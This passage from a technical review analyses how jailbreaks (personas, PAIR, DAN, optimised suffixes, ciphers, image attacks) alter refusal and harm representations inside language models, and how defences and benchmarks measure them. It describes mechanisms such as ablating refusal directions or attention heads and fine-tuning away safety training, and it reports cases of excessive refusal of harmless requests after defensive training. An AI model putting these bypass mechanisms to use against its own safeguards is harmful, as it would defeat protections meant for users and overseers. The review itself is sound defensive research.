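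Measuring a harmfulness score on matched pairs would test the claim directly. Each pair would contain a harmful request in the present and past tense, alongside a harmless request changed in the same way. Tense suits this test because changing it alters only a few words and can leave the final token the same.

### Attention heads that lose or gain activity under attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B across several kinds of attack, including optimised prompts, rewriting and long series of example conversations. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The filter makes the samples small, but it ensures that the results describe jailbreaks that worked.

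The researchers took a refusal direction from the middle layers and traced it back through the weights to measure each attention head's contribution. They then looked for heads whose contribution differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests and also changed under attack. In both Llama 2 and Llama 3, about 20 heads became less active under attack, mostly in the first few layers. Another 19 in Llama 2 and 17 in Llama 3 became more active, mostly in layers 5 to 12.

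The team tested the suppressed heads by reducing their contribution to refusal while the models processed plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Making the same change in about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few early heads can therefore cause a jailbreak, although real attacks may also work in other ways.

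The attacks weakened the refusal signal in the middle layers without removing it. The table shows the average absolute contribution of the heads in those layers.

| Input | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.397 | 0.0086 |
| Successful attack | 0.222 | 0.0062 |
| Successful attack, strengthened heads suppressed | 0.181 | 0.0053 |

After a successful attack, 56% of the signal remained in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the strengthened heads removed a further 18% of what was left in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. The measure ignores sign, so it also counts a strong push away from refusal as activity and can't show how much of the remaining signal still pushed towards refusal.

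Yin, Han and Li interpret the remaining signal as a lasting representation of harm, but the strengthened heads may instead respond to text that looks like a jailbreak, whatever request it contains. In their results for individual tokens, the original request's tokens affected the suppressed and strengthened heads in much the same way. The tokens added by the attack lowered the activity of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about as much. Measuring the strengthened heads on harmless requests with the same additions would test this explanation.

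The researchers also built a detector from a wider set of harm-sensitive activations and compared it with each model's own refusals. They used the macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to harmful and harmless prompts. The detector's performance relative to refusals depended on the model and the attack. On SALAD-Bench, which includes attacks, Gemma 2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976. On the adversarial prompts in HarmBench, the detector did slightly worse than Llama 2's refusals, scoring 0.797 compared with 0.832.

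### Harm signals during the reply

A model that fails to detect harm in a prompt might still detect it in its own reply. Chua and colleagues looked for this using the harmfulness and refusal directions they had computed from replies. They obtained the harmful replies needed for this computation by ablating the ordinary refusal direction, since the unmodified models would have refused.

During the reply, both DAN and PAIR scored high on harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, close to plain harmful requests, although PAIR's harmfulness value had been negative during the prompt. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm as it writes, but too late to change its response.

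These activations also reflect the topic and vocabulary of the reply, so a better comparison would pair harmful replies with harmless ones on the same topics, such as a phishing email with advice on spotting one. The researchers also plotted each kind of attack at the reply token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than it would at a fixed position.

The high refusal values are also odd, because the refusal direction points away from harmful replies, so a model that is writing harmful instructions should score low along it. Overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions may partly explain this, since an activation with a large harmfulness component will often have a large refusal component too. This applies particularly to Qwen2.5 7B, where the two directions are much more similar than in Llama.

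In Qwen, the reply directions also differ from the prompt directions of the same name. The prompt and reply harmfulness directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. A high harmfulness value during the reply is therefore weak evidence that a harm signal missing from the prompt has returned.

Changing the signal and observing the model's behaviour would give stronger evidence. Kwon did this with much smaller models and a different attack, and adding a harm direction during the reply restored some refusals. Harm information at this stage can evidently influence a model, but the experiment doesn't show whether DAN and PAIR leave enough of it in place to do so.

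### Training models to raise both signals

Chua and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method, also called HARC. If an attack lowers only one of the two signals, they reasoned, a model that had learned to raise them together would still refuse. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding value for refusal at the end of the template. The training penalties are

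$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. A hypothetical harmful prompt with a harmfulness value of 0.5 and a refusal value of 0.1 would get a penalty of 0 + 0.4, and training would push up only the refusal value. The method applies the same penalties during the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalises changes to its answers on harmless ones.

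The table shows results before and after training. The "attack success rate" in this study is the average of a judge's 1-to-5 scores, rescaled so that 0 means every reply declined and 1 means every reply fully complied. PAP rewrites requests persuasively, and DeepInception places them in nested fictional scenes. CoCoNot, like XSTest, measures how often the model refuses requests it should answer.

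| Model | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.109 → 0.035 | 0.074 → 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.091 → 0.026 | 0.094 → 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.048 → 0.065 | 0.020 → 0.074 |
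| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.605 → 0.047 | 0.647 → 0.095 | 0.208 → 0.013 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.004 → 0.035 | 0.027 → 0.148 |

Jailbreak scores fell sharply for every kind of reframing. The smaller models also refused fewer harmless XSTest questions than before, and their CoCoNot results changed little or improved. But both large models refused more harmless requests on both tests, and Qwen2.5 72B's refusal rate on harmless CoCoNot requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

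These tests use plain harmless requests, so a model that had learned to refuse all requests with role-play or persuasive language would still do well on them. Harmless requests in the same frames as the attacks would reveal this problem. A low jailbreak score can come with excessive refusals. RepBend, another method in the comparison, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's average jailbreak score to 0.019, but the model then refused every harmless request in both tests.

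Much of HARC's benefit comes from ordinary refusal training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score for three of the attacks was 0.492 before training. Teaching refusals while protecting the model's normal answers lowered it to 0.233. Adding the penalties on the two directions lowered it to 0.120 and cut XSTest refusals from 6.5% to 3.5%. The penalties account for less than a third of the total drop in the attack score.

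The success of the training doesn't prove that the original models had recognised the harm. The penalty formula raises harmfulness and refusal separately, with no term that makes one depend on the other, so the training could just as well have repaired weak recognition. DAN would be the cleanest test of the original idea, because in Llama it lowered only refusal and left the harmfulness value high. But Chua and colleagues did not include DAN among the four attacks they used to measure jailbreak success.

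The programming-task attack, CodeAttack, remained the hardest to stop. The researchers argue that its prompts have almost no component along either direction and so give the training almost nothing to amplify. The formula doesn't support this explanation. For an activation $x$ and a direction $v$, the strength of the training signal on the activation is

$$\big\lVert \nabla_x \cos(x,v) \big\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1-\cos^2(x,v)}}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

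which is largest when the cosine is zero. A simpler explanation is that the training data did not include the CodeAttack test prompts, and what the model learned from other harmful prompts carried over poorly to activations that look so different.

Someone with access to the weights could also remove HARC's protection by fine-tuning the model on only about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against prompts designed to defeat it.

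### Refusal through a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they reply, which gives them more time to detect a disguised harmful goal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the chain of thought. They used plain and deceptive harmful requests, and tested models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning.

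In several poorly protected models, the signal rose as the model reasoned, then levelled off about as high as in well-protected models. It dropped abruptly at the last few tokens of the chain of thought, where fixed template text marks the end of the reasoning. Well-protected models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. The researchers interpret the plateau as recognition of harm and the drop as suppression of refusal.

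The probe can't separate harm from refusal because the two always occurred together in its training data, which consisted of refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to harmless conversations. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) used a better design for separating them, with one probe that distinguishes harmful from harmless inputs and another that distinguishes refused from answered inputs. The second probe uses only harmful inputs, so it can't rely on a difference between harmful and harmless requests. Applying both probes along the same chain of thought would show whether the harm signal also falls at the end.

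The drop at the fixed end tokens could occur simply because the probe is reading different tokens. Benign prompts show no such drop at the same tokens, but their scores start low and have little room to fall. Cutting the reasoning short and inserting the end marker early was a more convincing test. The drop became smaller and the model refused more often, so the drop depends on the preceding reasoning and not only on the marker.

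Yin, Leong and colleagues also found a small number of attention heads that lowered the refusal signal at the end. Ablating these heads cut the attack success rate to below 10% in poorly protected models. Ablation adds no information about the request, so the result suggests that the models already had enough information to refuse. This inference holds only if the ablated models still answer harmless requests, because removing the heads could also make them refuse more often overall.

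Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the reasoning text influences a model's decision to refuse. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. If the decision came before the reasoning, replies from different chains would vary no more than replies from the same chain. In all four models, replies from the same chain varied substantially less, so at least part of the decision is made during the reasoning.

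For some prompts, the first sentence determined whether the model refused or complied. The researchers supplied different opening sentences to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's reasoning. The model almost always refused when the opening noted that someone was asking how to commit a crime, but usually complied when the opening presented the crime as something the model itself was trying to work out. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), two openings of the first kind scored 0.00 and 0.07, and two of the second kind scored 0.98 and 0.87. A Qwen model trained on the same source responded in a broadly similar way.

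The model had, in effect, reframed the request for itself. All of these openings named the same crime, so a failure to notice the topic doesn't explain the difference in outcome. Something besides the framing also mattered, because another first-person opening scored just 0.18 in Llama and 0.58 in Qwen. The researchers had selected prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. On prompts selected in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, settled on an outcome more gradually.

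Ablating a refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply with more harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tasks by a relative 5% to 30%. The direction therefore accounts for less of the refusal behavior in reasoning models than in chat models, and a low value along it at the end of the prompt is only weak evidence that the model will comply after reasoning.

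## Whether different jailbreak types have the same internal effect

A persona, a cipher and a string of optimised nonsense can each make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. If they all change the model's activations in the same way, one fix could block them all, but if each has its own effect, a fix built for known jailbreaks may fail on new ones.

### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) argued early on, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, that different jailbreak types share an internal effect. They applied 25 jailbreak types to 352 harmful requests in four chat models from 2023 and early 2024: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The types included personas, fictional framings, rules about the style of the answer, requests split into pieces, and optimised suffixes.

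For each type, they compared the jailbreak version of every request with its plain version. The jailbreak vector for type $j$ is the average change in activation over the set of requests $D$:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\big(x_{i}^{\text{jailbreak } j} - x_{i}^{\text{plain}}\big)$$

The activations come from a middle layer, at the end of the prompt. Subtracting the plain version's activations removes much of the request's topic. The resulting vector still contains everything the jailbreak added, including its length, its style and its effect on refusal.

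The team built vectors only for jailbreak types that worked well, which left 12 to 14 per model in the main test. Every pair of vectors had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas random directions have similarities near zero.

To test whether the similarity mattered, the team subtracted each vector in turn at every token position in 20 successful jailbreaks of each type. They also added the vectors while the model processed plain harmful requests. They used random vectors of the same length as a control. The ranges below cover all the jailbreak vectors for each model.

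| Model | Jailbreaks that still worked after subtracting a jailbreak vector (%) | After subtracting a random vector (%) | Plain harmful requests answered after adding a jailbreak vector (%) | After adding a random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14 | 57 | 43–89 | 19 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13 | 66 | 34–83 | 3 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4 | 61 | 27–93 | 0 |
| MPT 7B | 0–11 | 71 | 41–69 | 19 |

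Each figure in the first column of results is an average over all the types tested, and only one of those is the vector's own type, so a vector from one type stopped most jailbreaks of other types. The optimised suffixes were different for every request, and the vector built from them stopped every jailbreak tested in the three models where the team could build that vector.

Random vectors also stopped 29% to 43% of the jailbreaks, sometimes by damaging the reply. In Qwen1.5, for example, a random vector cut some replies off after a few words. Ball and colleagues report that the jailbreak vectors usually produced a direct refusal instead, with occasional quality problems such as repetition.

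The vectors may have little in common beyond the loss of refusal. The models refused most plain requests and answered the successful jailbreaks, so each vector should include the change from refusing to answering. Subtracting any of them pushes the model back towards refusing, however the jailbreak worked. The mitigation test also used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether subtracting the vectors would make the models refuse harmless ones.

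Most of these jailbreaks surround the request with extra instructions, which could also make their vectors similar. Computing vectors from harmless requests with the same instructions added would show how much of the similarity comes from the instructions alone.

The study provides much less evidence about translation and encoding than about reframing. The team left out Base64 and a letter-rotation cipher. They included requests in Italian, but these were not effective enough to yield a vector.

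### Whether jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful

Ball and colleagues suspected that the common effect was a drop in perceived harm. To measure perceived harm, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept most of the words and sentence structure, then used the difference in means between the two sets as a direction. Successful jailbreaks had a lower cosine similarity with this direction than plain harmful requests did. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT.

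This appears to conflict with later evidence that models often still recognise the harm in reframed requests. Part of the conflict comes from where Ball and colleagues measured activations. They call the position the last instruction token, but it is the tag that closes the user's turn, which is part of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template mainly encode refusal, and they list Ball and colleagues' 2024 study among those that treated a refusal direction as a harmfulness direction.

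If the direction mainly encodes refusal, a successful jailbreak would score low on it because the model is about to answer. The same prompt could still have a high harmfulness score a few tokens earlier, at the end of the request. So the 2024 result is compatible with Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT still recognizing the request as harmful, but it doesn't show that they did.

The token position doesn't fully explain the results. Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction tokens, which should depend less on the closing tag. The drop shrank in every model except MPT, but the overall pattern was similar. However, they apparently still read the jailbreaks at the same position, so refusal could still have affected the scores. Zhao and colleagues also found low harmfulness scores for some persuasive rewrites at the last instruction token, where the template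 can't be the cause.

The size of the drop is also hard to explain if the score measures only refusal. Requests hidden among poetry-writing tasks tended to lower the score more than most other types, although they worked only 30% to 63% of the time. An "evil confidant" persona worked on 97% of requests in Qwen1.5 but lowered the score less. The team computed these scores on successful jailbreaks only, so a score that measured only refusal should have been low for both. The direction may therefore mix refusal with harm and style.

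Measuring both token positions on the same jailbreaks, in the same models, would settle much of this.

### Probes on unseen attack types

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Their dataset has 10,800 attempts, which probably include the unmodified requests. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

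The probes predicted from the final token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed, and every request was harmful. On attack types that appeared in training, they were more than 80% accurate for the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma and Qwen.

The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Non-linear probes, which can combine features in more complicated ways, also did poorly on unseen attacks. The exception was Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as a model without safety fine-tuning. Probes on Ministral were consistently more accurate on unseen attacks. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

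A simpler explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the attacks. Success rates varied widely between attacks, and in Ministral the median attack worked 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe that recognises an attack can predict the outcome from that attack's usual success rate, without detecting how the attack works. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures prevents this only if the numbers are equal within each attack. A probe that relied on recognising attacks would fail on an unfamiliar one even if all attacks weakened refusal in the same way.

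The extra text in a new attack could also shift all the probe's scores for that attack to one side of the cut-off. Computing an AUC within each unseen attack would show whether the probe still ranks successful attempts above failed ones.

A second experiment tested whether the probes had found anything that affects behaviour. Kirch and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until a probe would predict success:

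$$x' = x - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from the target. Reversing the target pushes the model towards refusal. The team trained these probes on all the attack types but tested the interventions on 100 plain harmful requests. In the most effective case, pushing towards jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Pushing towards refusal reduced the rate, and the best version outperformed safety fine-tuning on the same data.

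The plain requests contained no attack, so the probes must have learned more than each attack's wording. They could still have learned a mixture of effects from particular attacks. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

### How shared and separate effects can coexist

A hypothetical model has activations with three entries. The first measures refusal, and the model refuses when it is above 2. The second changes only under personas and the third only under suffixes. A plain harmful request is at (4, 0, 0). The jailbreak vectors are

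$$v_{\text{persona}} = (-3, 3, 0), \qquad v_{\text{suffix}} = (-3, 0, 3)$$

and their cosine similarity is 9/18 = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found.

| Request | Activation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (4, 0, 0) | refuses |
| With the persona | (1, 3, 0) | answers |
| With the persona, suffix vector subtracted | (4, 3, −3) | refuses |
| With the persona, only the third entry of the suffix vector subtracted | (1, 3, −3) | answers |

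The suffix vector stops the persona jailbreak only because both vectors lower the first entry. A probe trained on persona jailbreaks might use a high second entry to predict success. That probe would miss a suffix jailbreak at (1, 0, 3), although a probe that used the first entry would have detected it. Jailbreak vectors can therefore transfer between attack types in the same model where a probe fails on unseen attacks.

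The example also gives a rough way to interpret a cosine similarity. Suppose every jailbreak vector is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a separate part $t_j$. If the separate parts all have the same length $\lVert t \rVert$ and are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other, then

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2}$$

A similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 would mean that the shared part accounts for 40% to 60% of each vector's squared length. Real vectors won't meet these conditions exactly, but the formula shows that moderately similar vectors can still have substantial separate effects.

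The last row of the table suggests a test in which researchers remove the refusal component from every jailbreak vector and repeat the experiment across types. If the vectors still stopped other types of jailbreak, the types would share more than a loss of refusal. Researchers would have to remove several refusal directions, because Wollschläger and colleagues found a cone of them and showed that ablating any one can suppress refusal.

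Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured the two parts separately for optimised suffixes. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then checked whether a suffix optimised for one harmful request also worked on the others. With $r$ as the refusal direction, they computed

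$$\text{push} = r^{\top}x_{\text{plain}} - r^{\top}x_{\text{suffix}}, \qquad \text{orthogonal shift} = \big\lVert (I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top})(x_{\text{suffix}} - x_{\text{plain}}) \big\rVert$$

The push is the movement away from refusal, and the orthogonal shift is the size of all other movement. With the first axis of the toy model as the refusal direction, the persona and the suffix each have a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 3.

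Suffixes with a large push were the most likely to work on other requests. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and its role depended on the model. Requests that started less far along the refusal direction were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other.

This supports a shared shift in the model's activations, with less important additional effects, but only within one family of attacks. Personas and ciphers might depend more on changes orthogonal to that shift. The shift is also hard to interpret as a change in whether the model recognizes harm, because the researchers used the usual refusal direction, which mixes harm with refusal.

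### Detecting jailbreaks in different models

Newer work shows that jailbreak prompts are recognisable in many models. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) compared jailbreak prompts with benign ones in eight models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. These included base models, chat models, a Llama model with its refusal training disabled, and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

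For each layer, they stacked the activations into a three-dimensional array $X$, indexed by prompt, token position and activation entry. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

$$X \approx \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k \circ b_k \circ c_k$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. The vector $a_k$ contains how strongly each prompt shows pattern $k$, so every prompt gets 20 numbers, one per pattern. A small classifier trained on these numbers separated jailbreak prompts from benign ones well in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

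The researchers describe the patterns as consistent across models, but they fitted new patterns and a new classifier for each model. The result shows that the method works on many models, though jailbreaks could still move those models in different directions.

Base models such as GPT-J had no training to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of refusal can't explain why their activations separated the prompts. The jailbreaks were mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, and the classifiers may have detected these distinctive kinds of text. The study included no optimised suffixes and did not test the classifiers on jailbreak types left out of training.

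Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to choose layers to skip while the modified Llama model processed a prompt. With those layers skipped, 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts failed to produce a harmful answer, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal reply. But a truncated or incoherent reply to a jailbreak counted as a success, so skipping layers may have damaged the replies instead of reversing what the jailbreaks did. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play.

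### A separate state for jailbroken inputs

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared harmful inputs that a model refused with ones it answered. They studied three vision-language models (7 to 19 billion parameters), which take both text and images. Adding an image to a harmful request can be enough to get these models to answer it.

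In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the activations for harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs formed three groups. The activations varied most along a direction that separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and second most along one that separated refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Small classifiers distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers. Many jailbroken replies also contained safety warnings. The researchers conclude that the model recognises the harm but enters a distinct state in which it fails to refuse.

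Three groups can appear without a special jailbreak mechanism, though. A third group appears whenever refusal falls but harm stays high, as with the reframed request in the toy model from the first section. The harmless and harmful inputs may also have differed in topic.

The interventions provide better evidence for a shared effect. Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction from the average activations of answered and refused harmful inputs, then measured how far the image moved each input along it:

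$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}, \qquad s = d^{\top}\big(x_{\text{text and image}} - x_{\text{text only}}\big)$$

They computed nine versions of the direction in LLaVA, from three datasets with three types of image each. At layer 19, every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Both groups used to compute each direction contained images, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the similarity.

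The team's defence subtracts $s\,d$ from the activation when this component makes up a large enough part of the image's effect. They computed one direction per layer from 50 answered and 50 refused inputs in one dataset, where the text itself was clearly harmful. The table shows attack success rates in LLaVA.

| Input | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with a related image and printed keywords | 84.9 | 12.4 |
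| Harmful detail moved from the text to the image | 67.0 | 35.3 |
| Image optimised to cause a jailbreak | 76.1 | 11.3 |
| Shuffled text and image | 85.2 | 14.9 |

The direction also worked on attacks that weren't used to compute it. As a defence, it was less effective in LLaVA when the harmful detail was in the image, but attack success on the same inputs fell from about 67% to below 10% in the other two models. Adding the direction to inputs that LLaVA had refused made it answer 68% to 80% of them. The defence barely changed LLaVA's scores on three ordinary benchmarks, although these don't include harmless inputs that look like attacks.

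The direction comes from contrasting answered inputs with refused ones, so it must include a loss of refusal, as the 2024 jailbreak vectors do. The shared effect could be limited to that final step. The method also can't be applied to text-only jailbreaks, because it measures the effect of adding an image. It therefore doesn't show whether translated and encoded requests would move a model along the same direction.

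### Transfer between models

A jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether this happens more often when the two models represent ordinary text in similar ways. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

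Activations from different models can have different numbers of entries, so the researchers couldn't compare them directly. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in that model's activation space. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbour links in two models, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If two models had 50 of the 100 neighbours in common for every instruction, they would share 50 of 150 different links per instruction, a similarity of 0.33.

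The team sampled ten replies to each jailbreak and used the average harmfulness score on one model to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed on another. The predictions were good for every pair of models with highly similar representations, but also for some dissimilar pairs, so similar representations were not necessary for transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

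Similar models often come from the same family, so they could be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks for reasons other than their similarity. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In one of three such experiments, they trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They included some of Qwen's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests, but none of Llama's replies to such requests. The training made the two models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks crafted for the retrained Qwen then worked better on Llama.

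This is good evidence that jailbreaks depend on how models represent ordinary text as well as on gaps in safety training. It is weaker evidence that different jailbreak types have the same effect. Personas and encodings could each exploit a different weakness, and similar models could share both weaknesses. Pooling 33 strategies can also make transfer look more predictable, because some strategies work on many models and others on few. Calculating transfer separately for each strategy would show whether models that share a weakness to personas also share a weakness to encodings.

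Jailbreaks can also transfer better in one direction than the other between two models, which a symmetric measure of similarity can't explain. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama. Llama was harder to jailbreak, so a suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals may have been more than strong enough for Qwen.

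## Classifying shifts by their internal effects

Existing catalogues group jailbreaks by how the user changes the text. Another option is to group the kinds of shift by their effects inside the model. A translation and a role-play would fall in the same group if the model detected the harm in both and still answered. This scheme would also separate two ciphers that look alike to a person if the model could decode only one of them.

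Such a classification could help a developer who has trained a model to refuse role-play jailbreaks and wants to know which other jailbreaks the training stops. But no published study appears to have built a full classification from activations and tested it for this use. The closest work comes from Ball and colleagues, who looked for clusters among their jailbreak types, and Chua and colleagues, who placed three attacks on a map of harmfulness and refusal.

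### How MLCommons assigns its categories

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* takes its four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms from an earlier paper by the same programme, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. In that paper, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) call their taxonomy "mechanism-first". A mechanism is something the prompt does, such as assigning a persona or encoding the text. They assume no access to the model's weights or activations.

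The labels are designed for a public benchmark. Independent annotators must give the same prompt the same label. The sample must cover different manipulations, so that well-known styles don't dominate it. New attacks must fit in without changing the labels of old ones, or results from different years would not be comparable. Prompts that combine several techniques, with none dominant, are out of scope for now.

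Classifying shifts by their internal effects would break two of these rules. Annotators would have to run a particular model to label a prompt, and the label might change with that model's next version. Such a classification therefore couldn't replace the MLCommons taxonomy as the basis of a benchmark, but it could help explain the benchmark's results.

The MLCommons team tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, both plain and transformed. On average, transforming the requests raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. Encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the transformed requests than to the plain ones.

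The team offers several explanations for these three systems. A system may have failed to decode the prompt, or it may have detected the attack and refused because of the prompt's form. The automated evaluator may also have misread an obfuscated reply. The team acknowledges that its results can't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because if a system can't decode a prompt, its successor may learn to and become vulnerable, while a system that reacts to the form may also refuse harmless requests.

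The evaluator's errors add uncertainty. On a set of responses labelled by people, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If that error rate applied to the whole benchmark, no category could have a reported unsafe rate below 37.9%. Some do, so the evaluator must have made this error less often on the benchmark, but the published figures don't show how much less often.

People also disagree about how to classify jailbreaks without looking inside the model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses seven families, including one for persuasion and one called "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment". The second name describes an effect on the model, but the researchers based their families on earlier taxonomies and on attacks from a red-teaming challenge. A fair comparison should therefore compare a classification by internal effects with more than one human-made classification.

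### The argument for a model-centred classification

The case for the proposal rests on four premises:

1. Researchers can measure the internal effects of a shift axis reliably.
2. These effects fall into stable groups.
3. The groups hold across layers and models.
4. The groups predict something useful, such as whether safety training on one axis helps on another.

The fourth premise matters most, because groups that predict nothing only describe the shifts. The third is only partly necessary, because a classification that held for a single model could still guide that model's training. Developers would have to redo it for each new model, though.

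### Measuring the effects

Researchers already have good methods for some of the measurements. They can ask a model to restate a request, and they can count refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same form. Chowdhury and colleagues also show how to measure internal changes carefully, by choosing intervention settings on one set of requests and evaluating them on others.

Classifiers such as Kadali and Papalexakis's can also detect jailbreaks from activations, but detecting a jailbreak is easier than measuring how it affects harm recognition.

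Harm recognition is the weakest of the measurements. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that an internal detector's behaviour may depend on its reference and calibration data as well as on the request. For example, Aziz and colleagues' classifier suggests that Qwen2.5 7B recognises the harm in Amharic requests, while Balani and Panda's probe suggests that it barely does.

### Whether the effects form groups

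Ball and colleagues provide the best evidence that these shifts fall into groups. They plotted how each jailbreak changed the model's activations for each request, along the directions in which these changes varied most. Jailbreaks of the same type clustered together, even the optimised suffixes.

In the two Vicuna models, larger groups also appeared. Rules about the style of the answer lay near each other, as did evil personas and fictional framings. The pattern was weaker in Qwen1.5 and MPT. The researchers note that the clusters resemble the way a person would sort the prompts by meaning. This is a problem for the proposal, because there is little reason to measure activations if they only reproduce the human categories.

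In the same study, subtracting the vector for one jailbreak type stopped most jailbreaks of other types. Grouping the types by this effect would put nearly all of them together, although many would stay separate if they were grouped by the plotted changes.

A shift axis may also have no single effect to classify. Chowdhury and colleagues divided their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A component that had little effect alone could have a large one when the others were present. "Role-play" may therefore be too broad a label, and a classification would have to specify which components were combined.

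### Whether groups hold across layers and models

Chua and colleagues' map of harmfulness and refusal depends on the layer. They selected layers for their training method with a score that combines four cosine similarities:
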